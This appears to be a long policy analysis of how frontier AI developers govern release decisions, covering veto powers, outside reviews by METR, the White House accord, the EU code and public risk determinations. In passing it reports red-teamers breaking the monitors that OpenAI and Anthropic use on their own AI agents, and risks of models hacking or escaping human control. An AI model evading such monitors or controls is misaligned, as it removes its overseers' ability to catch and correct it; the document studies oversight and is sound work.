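OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from different parts of the company, only makes recommendations. "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI says leadership can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

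If the chief executive has the final say on releases, nobody below the board can stop one that the chief executive wants. The arrangement does make clear who is responsible for a bad release, and it avoids giving the decision to an officer who answers only for accidents and might therefore refuse everything.

In ambiguous cases, the group has the final word on whether the framework covers a model, which matters because a model outside the framework needs no review under it. However, leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. OpenAI expects the chair to rotate, so leadership could replace a difficult one without explaining a dismissal.

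The main check on the chief executive is the board, which may reverse a decision "where necessary". Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. If a released model runs only on OpenAI's own systems, the company can withdraw it after a reversal and limit the harm, but a reversal would come too late if OpenAI had published the model's weights. The framework also doesn't require anyone to tell the directors when leadership overrules the group, so they may not know there is a decision to reverse.

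Formal power over a chief executive can also be hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, shortly before the company published the first version of its safety framework. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The dispute was not about a decision under the framework, but it may make directors more reluctant to reverse a release.

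### Anthropic's officer, board and Trust

At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk report and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow from it. The officer's duties include approving relevant development and deployment decisions, so the officer can presumably refuse them.

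But Anthropic's policy doesn't specify what happens if the two disagree, or who can dismiss the officer. It doesn't bar the officer from owning shares in the company, though it bars outside reviewers of the risk reports from having any financial interest in the company.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of the decision after the executives have made it. Anthropic designed the Trust so that its members would have no financial stake in the company and would eventually elect most of its directors. Both bodies must approve a risk report if a major reason for the decision to go ahead is "marginal risk analysis", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

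This is a real veto, but its scope is uncertain. GovAI described version 3.0 as requiring the board's approval for decisions "partly based" on marginal risk, which would cover more decisions than "a major role" does. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so an executive whose own decision might need the board's approval would presumably judge first whether it does. The board could object later, since it receives the report and the staff's comments either way.

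In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. These powers make the Trust less dependent on what executives tell it, but they don't let it block a release.

Anthropic's board also has to approve changes to the policy, after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the advisory group recommends changes to the framework and leadership decides on them. Unless the board steps in, OpenAI's chief executive can therefore rewrite a rule that blocks a release, while Anthropic's chief executive needs the board's approval first.

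### An unnamed governance body

Google DeepMind's rule for releases is harder to map onto the five roles, because it doesn't identify the members of the internal governance body that judges the remaining risk. Outsiders can't tell whether the members are safety researchers or the managers of the product to be released, or whether the body could refuse a release that the chief executive wanted. If the body made a bad decision, nobody outside the company would know whom to hold responsible.

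Most companies have a written procedure for deciding whether to proceed, but they don't give anyone independent the job of objecting. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks don't make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic documented a similar position. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit, in which staff who took no part in a decision check whether the company followed its own procedures.

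Governance is probably the easiest part of a framework to improve, since copying peers' best provisions would raise a median company's score from 20% to 75%. It is also easy to fake, because a company can create a chief risk officer by adding a paragraph to its framework. An insincere company would find it much harder to copy a provision for an officer whom its chief executive can't overrule or remove.

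### Refusals and disputes in 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its latest model by six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company was also limiting employees' use of the model. Without better safeguards, the model was more likely to help bad actors or take unauthorized actions such as hacking. Chief executive Dario Amodei did not rule out a longer delay if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

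The delay is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes refuse to release their own product, but much weaker evidence that anyone could refuse them. Amodei is one of the two people who decide, and his announcement doesn't show what would have happened if he had wanted to release the model and the Responsible Scaling Officer had not. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. The delay shows that Anthropic's leaders were willing to do this, and a secure veto would let someone require it of them.

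The financial cost of the refusal is also uncertain. Amodei called such delays costly, and the company presumably lost some sales. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that its shares jumped on the news, so investors may have welcomed the delay.

OpenAI had also slowed its work on Astra in August, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). When OpenAI confirmed in September that the model had reached the Critical threshold, it wrote "We now believe". That wording could mean that leadership reluctantly accepted the advisory group's recommendation or that it decided without the group, and only the first would show that the advisers have influence.

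*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses models, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. Whoever is right, OpenAI's framework doesn't assign the testing to a named team, so the company could disband one without amending the text. The advisory group would then depend on reports from whoever took over the work.

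### Three hard cases

If a framework gives a safety officer a veto but lets the chief executive dismiss the officer, the officer can probably refuse once. The chief executive can then appoint someone more agreeable and release the model a week later without breaking the framework. The veto still has some value, because a dismissal just before a launch attracts attention and the officer may talk about it. If the officer has a one-year term, the chief executive can attract less attention by letting it expire.

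Fear of dismissal can also make the officer less useful long before any open conflict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chief executive and the officer, each judging alone, would approve 20% of dangerous releases. If their judgments are independent, both will approve only 4% of dangerous releases. If the officer instead goes along with the chief executive nine times out of ten, that figure rises to about 18%, so requiring the second signature stops very few dangerous releases.

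An unused veto is ambiguous. Staff may expect a refusal and fix problems before they ask for approval, or the veto holder may never dare to refuse. It takes many decisions to tell which, because even a careful officer who would refuse one proposal in 20 has a 60% chance of approving ten in a row. The events before each approval are more informative, for example whether the company ever postponed a launch for further tests after the officer objected.

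The same problem arises when a company always follows a committee's advice, because leadership may respect the committee, or the committee may recommend only what leadership will accept. OpenAI's advisory group has some reason to tailor its advice this way, since leadership appoints it and the framework commits it to strive for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. Outsiders could judge this better if they could compare the group's recommendations with the test results. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployment decisions, but not specifically what the group recommended. Employees can request a summary of the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, so leadership would find it hard to hide an override from staff.

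### Making a refusal credible

Secure tenure would do the most to protect an officer's power to refuse, because other protections help little if the officer expects to be fired for using them. A company could appoint the officer for three years, allow only the board to dismiss them, and promise to announce any dismissal and the reason for it. It could also keep the officer's pay independent of launches and the share price.

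The officer also needs direct access to the board. If the chief executive and the officer disagree, the directors should hear from both before the release. They could still overrule an officer who was too cautious, but they would have to do so knowingly and record their reasons.

Publishing dissent would let outsiders see some of this. A system card could report what the advisers recommended and whether the decision-makers followed it, leaving out dangerous technical details. Advisers might be less candid if their views would be published, so a short statement of agreement or disagreement may work better than the full discussion. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) already ends with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, where an overseer could disagree in public.

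Staff reports matter because the officer and the board can act only on what they know. Anthropic lets staff report possible violations anonymously, gives them a choice of recipients, and promises to protect them from retaliation. The board receives quarterly updates and is told promptly if the company substantiates a report involving a material safety risk. At least 200 employees see each risk report in full, which gives many people a chance to notice if it misdescribes what the company does. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

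Under Anthropic's framework, a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. The framework has no such rule for reports about the chief executive, who shares the final decision and is probably harder for an employee to accuse.

OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns under a separate policy and promises to investigate possible violations and correct those it confirms. But its framework doesn't commit the company to reporting confirmed violations to the board. Such reports would matter most if an employee believed the chief executive had ignored the advisory group, because only the board could reverse the chief executive's decision.

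## Outside verification

A safety officer with secure tenure still works for the company, and so do the staff who supply the officer's evidence. Outside verification brings in a body that the company doesn't control. "External review" can refer to any of four activities, only one of which directly checks whether a company followed its framework.

### Four kinds of external review

A tester tries to find out what a model can do or whether its safeguards work. A reviewer judges whether the evidence supports the developer's argument that the risk is acceptable. An auditor compares what the company did with what its framework required. A certifier declares that the company meets a standard that someone else wrote.

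Suppose a framework requires two people to approve any access to the model weights, and staff often ignore the rule. Testing the model won't reveal this. A reviewer may read about the rule in the company's risk report and find it reassuring. An auditor who examines the access records will discover the breaches. A certifier will too, but only if the standard requires such an audit.

The value of each kind of outside verification depends on who chooses and pays the reviewer, what the reviewer can see and for how long, who controls publication, and whether a bad result has any effect.

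| | Testing a model | Reviewing the argument | Auditing compliance | Certifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice and payment | Matters least, since others can repeat many tests after release | Matters more, since the result depends on judgment | The executives under audit should not choose the auditor | A company that picks its certifier can look for a lenient one |
| Access | The model, with safeguards on and off | The unredacted report and the data behind it | Records, logs and staff | Whatever the standard covers |
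| Time | Enough before release to fix problems | Enough before the decision that the argument supports | Regular visits, some without notice | Repeat checks before a certificate expires |
| Publication | Results and test conditions | Conclusions, and where redactions affect them | Every serious breach | Refusals and withdrawals |
| Effect of a bad result | More safeguards or a delay | A corrected report or a new decision | Correction and a report to the board | No certificate |

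Access also includes the right to choose what to examine. If 50 of 1,000 access records show a breach, an auditor who draws 30 at random has about a 79% chance of finding at least one. If the company picks the 30, it can make sure the auditor finds none.

So far, most external reviewers of AI developers have either run tests or reviewed an argument. In September 2026, METR (2026) published a preliminary assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. METR had access to the model, including its visible reasoning, for ten business days, but most of its evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR worked unpaid and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. In November, METR (2026) published a summary on similar terms for Mythos 5.2, and thought the model was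 unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Such findings help outsiders judge whether a model is near a threshold, but not whether the company did what its framework requires.

Testers can also examine a company's safeguards. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, did the same at OpenAI and also succeeded.

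### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that the risk from its models is acceptable. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in the February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

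In its next report, in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

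METR used figures in the private version of the report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. That is 1.5% short of a doubling, a gap far too small to measure reliably. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and judged that the public report had understated the acceleration.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI plausibly doubles the rate of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low. But the review also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

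Anthropic deserves some credit for choosing to share the private version, because METR couldn't have found the discrepancy about the acceleration without it. But the review appeared on November 5, almost four months after the date of the models it covered. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier pace, in that time it made as much progress as it once would have in more than seven months. A review this late can correct the public record, but it can't affect how the company used those models in the meantime.

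### The November assessment

On the same day, METR published its own study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working on the study from August 12 to October 29. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens to use its models, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

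METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Brinsa notes that the team was not unanimous about the doubling.

Readers can check only part of the evidence for METR's conclusion. The main public evidence is a composite of benchmark scores, which METR found had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave anything from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR also had other evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found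 most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Without that right, a company could delete the most damaging evidence and leave a review that looked complete but unconvincing. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of this review at least know that METR's case is stronger than the published part. They still have to trust METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal," as Brinsa quotes METR saying.

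METR's terms varied a good deal over a few months:

| METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 | What METR worked from | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Mythos 5.1, September | Ten business days with the model, and information from Anthropic | Could edit the summary, subject to METR's approval |
| Review of the misalignment section of the August report, October | The internal risk report only | Could veto publication or redact any part |
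| Review of the automated-research section, November | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose this |
| Assessment of acceleration, November | Internal data and about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose this |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had the weakest terms for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they reported that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. The assessment of acceleration had better terms but lost most of its best evidence. So a company's formal powers don't show how much it will remove. That seems to depend more on how sensitive the subject is, and outsiders may most need to see the evidence on the most sensitive subjects.

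### From review to audit

METR came close to an audit in November when it questioned a determination that Anthropic had made under its own policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as concluding from METR's assessment and the policy's text that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. On November 10, Anthropic announced its own finding on the threshold. A full audit would also have checked what the policy required from the day of the crossing and whether Anthropic did it.

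In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, and to report incidents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The announcement describes the evaluators' task as sharing evidence and conclusions about the risks of building Anthropic's models, which is closer to reviewing an argument than to auditing compliance. An outsider should therefore look for a published list of the commitments METR checked and the result for each.

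OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on September 12. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the agreements give them less than employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments to the White House and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

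### The White House commitment and its auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made commitments to the White House at the end of September 2026, when they signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan focused on independent audits and "robust internal controls", within a system that remains self-regulatory. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". Under that wording, a company can satisfy the pledge by working with a testing group that never examines compliance.

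The accord set no dates. On December 3, the companies (with SpaceX, xAI's parent, now listed in its place) agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. As Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports, each company is to do the following:

- By December 31, 2026: form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
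- By January 31, 2027: have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These commitments are easy to check because a company either has an auditor on January 1 or doesn't. But Stan points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on December 31, receive no report for two years and still meet the January 1 deadline. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) also describes the accord as nonbinding.

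The deadline for hiring auditors also falls, awkwardly, a month before the deadline for the standards they might be expected to check. Because those standards are internal, a company may word them too vaguely for any auditor to find a breach. Readers can learn more from the auditor's contract than from the hiring itself, particularly from whether it covers the company's whole safety framework and lets the auditor publish an unfavorable finding.

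### Government institutes and the EU code

Government testers have a different relationship with developers because taxpayers fund them. They can also draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and its US counterpart jointly tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The developers took part voluntarily, so the institutes also relied on their cooperation for access.

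Government institutes test AI models but do not certify them. When the UK government launched its institute in 2023, it said the institute would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. A developer that cites a government test as approval of its model therefore overstates what the institute provides.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice make a standing commitment to have independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, the code's term for large-scale harms, in addition to running their own tests. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets.

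Under the code, a company can skip outside testing if its model is at least as safe as a suitable model that has already gone through the process, or if an early search found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Both exceptions are reasonable, but the company initially judges whether each applies, and it also selects the evaluator.

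The code relies first on the company to assess its own compliance with the framework and report to the EU's AI Office. The AI Office can then request documents and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and legal penalties back these powers. This comes closer than the White House accord to an audit the company can't cancel, though the regulator holds those powers, not the evaluator the company hired.

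### Secrecy, scarce expertise and dependence on access

Anthropic's reason for its redactions has some merit. If METR had published exactly how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, competitors might have copied the methods, and the faster race could have made everyone less safe. But a company that wanted to hide embarrassing evidence could give the same reason, and readers can't tell which motive is the real one. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa.

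One solution is to show the full evidence to a second reader with no commercial use for it, such as a government institute. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Heavy redaction is also avoidable. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

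Giving outside reviewers access also creates a security risk, because each reviewer is another target for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Reviewers can reduce the risk by working on the company's own systems. At least 200 Anthropic employees already see each risk report in full, so a few more readers add little risk.

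A shortage of qualified reviewers is harder to fix. METR appears on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists and also gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. More money may help, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field isn't ready for much of what people call auditing. There is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute.

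Cotra's objection applies more to reviews of an argument than to audits of compliance. Even without a science of loss of control, an auditor can check whether two people approved access to the weights, whether the board received its quarterly update, or whether a promised test took place before release. An ordinary auditing firm could do much of this work now. It would get stuck on duties such as "sufficiently minimize", because checking them requires the same unsettled judgment about risk as reviewing an argument. Companies that want useful audits therefore have a reason to write commitments that an auditor can check.

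Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence and staff to check Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges also argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but banks can't dismiss those supervisors.

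Gyges is right that METR lacks authority over Anthropic. It can embarrass the company but can't stop a release. The evidence on independence is mixed. METR published a critical review in May, received much deeper access in August, and published another unwelcome finding in November. This is some evidence that Anthropic doesn't punish criticism, although outsiders can't know whether METR would have been harsher if it hadn't needed continued access. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. METR takes no fee, but it needs Anthropic's data to do this kind of work.

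Companies could make outside evaluators less dependent on them without finding new reviewers. A developer could let its board or a government institute choose the evaluator, sign a fixed contract of, say, three years, and agree that the evaluator may announce publicly if the company ends the contract early or refuses access.

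## Public reporting of determinations

Outside evaluators can dispute a developer's conclusion only if the developer has stated one. Many companies publish pages of test scores, but a score doesn't commit the company to a view of the danger. Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 62% of the questions on a virology test. Later findings about the model's danger wouldn't make that figure false. But if the developer also states that the model can't help a novice make a known pathogen, a university trial could publicly show that the statement is wrong.

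A determination also links the evidence to what the framework requires. Once a company announces that a model crossed a threshold, outsiders can look up the required response and ask whether the company carried it out. If the company publishes only scores, it can put off answering that question indefinitely.

### What a checkable determination contains

A determination needs eight things: the model and version, the threshold, the finding, the evidence, the remaining doubt, who decided, the date, and the response that follows. They fit into one paragraph, as in this invented example:

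> On March 3, 2027, our chief executive and safety officer determined that the February 20 version of Model A had not crossed the biology threshold in version 4 of our framework. In a laboratory trial, novices completed 14% of the steps with the model and 11% without it. We put the chance that we are wrong at 20%, mainly because the trial lasted only two weeks. We will release the model with our standard filters and repeat the trial by June.

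The model version matters because developers often update a model without renaming it. If the version isn't reported and an outsider later finds a dangerous ability, the company could reply that it had tested a different version. The framework's version matters too. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment without change logs and reasons for the changes.

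When a company states its doubt about a finding as a number, readers can judge its record over time. If it gives each of ten separate findings a 20% chance of being wrong, about two should turn out wrong. If five do, the company was probably overconfident, since bad luck alone would produce five or more errors only about 3% of the time.

Google DeepMind's technical report on Gemini 2.5, from June 2025, had several of these elements. The company found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached its critical level for cyberattacks but had passed an earlier "alert threshold", and that later versions might reach the critical level within months. It responded by speeding up work on safeguards. But its framework does not name the decision-makers.

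When OpenAI found in September 2026 that Astra was below the High threshold for self-improvement, it named the model and the threshold and reported test scores. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership responsible for the decision.

### Anthropic's finding of November 10, 2026

Anthropic announced its most consequential determination of 2026 in its *S-1/A-2*, an amended prospectus for its planned sale of shares. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company determined it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The company based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

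A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the policy doesn't require any single model to meet the threshold. It counts the threshold as met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubled rate of progress, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

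| Element | Anthropic's statement of November 10 |
|---|---|
| Model and version | None, because the finding concerns future models and the overall pace |
| Threshold | AI-accelerated research, as its policy defines it |
| Finding | Met |
| Evidence | Expectations and the rate of progress, without the forecasts behind them |
| Remaining doubt | Anthropic continues "to assess the underlying data" |
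| Who decided | "We" |
| Date | Filed on November 10; on November 2 the company had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| Response | Anthropic is "evaluating the implications" and will report further |

There is good reason to allow a finding based on expectations, because a company that waits for proof may act too late. By the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research that produced it is already over. Anthropic acknowledged on November 2 that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it occurred.

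A company's expectation can be shown wrong only if the company states how much change it expects and by when. According to Zinner, Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. If progress in 2027 turns out to be 1.6 times the old pace, Anthropic could say it had meant 2028.

Disclosing the finding in a prospectus also affects how much it reveals. Misleading investors can be expensive, so a company has reason to take a prospectus seriously. But it is more likely to be sued for leaving out a risk than for overstating one, which encourages it to warn about anything plausible. Safety researchers could also have missed the finding, since Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

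Outsiders could at least apply the published threshold themselves without seeing the redacted evidence. Cotra did so in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), four days before the filing.

### What the finding triggered

The finding did not trigger a halt. Version 3.4 of the policy instead lists what Anthropic plans to do at this threshold:

- Complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers.
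- Keep logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behavior by staff or AI systems.
- Assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings.
- Improve its own search for jailbreaks.
- Publish risk reports on progress, and have at least one disinterested outside party review them.

Two of the policy's firmer duties may not apply yet, because they depend on findings about a particular model. Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a significantly redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one it concludes has crossed this threshold. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed in public. A finding about the company's overall pace doesn't clearly trigger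 either duty. A stricter reader could argue that the review should follow anyway, because Anthropic wrote the threshold to match its definition of "highly capable". The policy should settle this, because otherwise the company can declare the threshold met and still argue that the review isn't due.

Anthropic's regular risk reports come every three to six months. The last one appeared in August, so the next is due by February 2027.

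Under a 2025 version of the policy, if a model had passed a threshold, Anthropic could deploy or store it only with the stricter ASL-3 safeguards in place, or had to reduce the risk promptly until they were. The newer policy requires less of Anthropic when a threshold has been met. This should make the company more willing to announce that one has been met, which was one of its aims in rewriting the policy. But the announcement is also weaker evidence that the company will keep its word when that is difficult.

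Anthropic did delay some of its work later that month. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company postponed the first main stage of training for its next model from November to January. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve future ones, which is directly relevant to AI-accelerated research. Neither step is on the policy's list for this threshold, so readers can't tell whether the finding led to them. Anthropic could have made this clear by publishing its response along with the finding.

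### Missing and late reports

A developer can avoid a damaging determination by not publishing one, or by publishing it after the public has started using the model. Three well-known cases occurred in 2025.

| Model | Public release | Safety report | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | Model card on April 16 | The first release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | No system card | It was "not a frontier model" |
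| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | Model card on August 20 | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

The reporting delay for Grok 4 was the most serious, because xAI had committed in its draft framework to share evaluation results. For six weeks, people could use the model, but outsiders couldn't compare it with the draft's example thresholds. The adviser said xAI had run tests but didn't give the results.

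Google's explanation confuses whether a model is finished with whether the public is exposed to its risks. If anyone can use an experimental model, it can do as much harm as a finished one with the same abilities and safeguards. A reporting duty should therefore begin when outsiders get access, whatever the company calls the release.

OpenAI's explanation is more reasonable, since a full report on every minor model would waste effort. But calling GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model" is itself a judgment about risk, and OpenAI could have published it as a determination. Two sentences would be enough to name an earlier model that has a full report and state that GPT-4.1 is no more dangerous than that model in any area the framework covers. Outsiders could then test that claim.

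Some gaps in 2026 are missing subjects rather than missing documents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no data on automated AI research in xAI's evaluations, and no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release. Anthropic wrote in November that it planned to publish more "soon" on overall trends in acceleration, but without a date, readers can't tell when that report is late.

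### A "below threshold" finding without reasons

A company that states only that a model "does not reach any threshold" is making a claim that could prove false, but outsiders may have to wait for an accident or an expensive trial to find out. Until then, they can infer very little from it about whether the company is careful or careless, because either kind can publish the same sentence.

Outsiders can object sooner when a company publishes its reasons. METR could criticize Anthropic's staff survey, for example, because Anthropic had disclosed that it relied on one. A company that gives no reasons avoids this kind of criticism, so a scorecard shouldn't count a lack of criticism in the company's favor.

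### Precautionary findings

In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had done much the same with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. Both companies applied the stricter safeguards without settling whether their model had crossed the threshold.

This is usually good for safety, and the safeguards cost money. But nobody can later show that the finding was wrong, because the company didn't commit to an answer. Readers also learn little about how quickly the danger is growing, because a model with a 10% chance of being over the threshold may get the same label as one with a 90% chance.

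A company may also be cautious only when caution causes it little disruption. Treating a model as High in biology when the filters are ready is much less disruptive than treating it as Critical when the framework requires a halt. Outsiders should therefore compare how much doubt the company tolerates at each threshold. If a 10% chance of crossing one threshold is enough to trigger filters, but a 40% chance of crossing another isn't enough to trigger a halt, the disruption a halt would cause is probably influencing the finding. Outsiders can make this comparison only if the company publishes its estimate along with the precautionary label.

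### Models used only inside the company

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, so a model that stays inside the company may never get one. Such a model can still speed up AI research and may have access to the systems that train its successors, and outsiders can't test it themselves. Holding models back, as Anthropic did in November 2026, makes this problem worse. It keeps a dangerous model away from the public, but it may also delay the report on what the model can do.

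Anthropic's policy partly fills this gap. Its risk reports must cover internal models that significantly raise the risk from misalignment or automated research, including, at a minimum, any model the company deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Each report must also discuss whether decisions made since the previous report to start using such models still seem reasonable.

Anthropic's 30-day deadline is weak because it runs from the company's own determination, not from the model's first use. If staff start using a model on March 1 and the company takes 60 days to decide that the model poses significantly greater risks, the analysis is not due until May 30, after three months of use. By then, staff may have used the model to help build its replacement. Starting the deadline on the first day of broad internal use would remove the incentive to decide slowly.

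The Future of Life Institute's reviewers want OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before a model is widely used inside the company. OpenAI would then have to make its determination while it could still keep the model from most of its staff, though it could publish that determination a few weeks later.

Outsiders must rely heavily on a company to report its determinations honestly. GovAI values Anthropic's risk reports for their transparency but notes that they still largely depend on self-reporting. Anthropic does promise a roughly annual third-party review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could compare internal deployment records with publication dates without judging the risk itself.

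### Redactions

Developers have good reasons to leave some details out of public reports. A determination about biological weapons shouldn't include the steps that a model got right, and a security report shouldn't reveal which defenses are weakest. Anthropic's policy also allows redactions for legal compliance, intellectual property and privacy. The company must disclose each redaction in the public report and aims to give a brief reason.

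The policy usefully defines a report as "significantly redacted" if someone with only the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each make that judgment, so executives can't block the Trust's judgment by disagreeing with it.

By this standard, a company can more easily justify withholding its methods than its results. In August, for example, Anthropic could have published its private estimate of the acceleration, and its doubts about that estimate, while telling competitors almost nothing about its methods.

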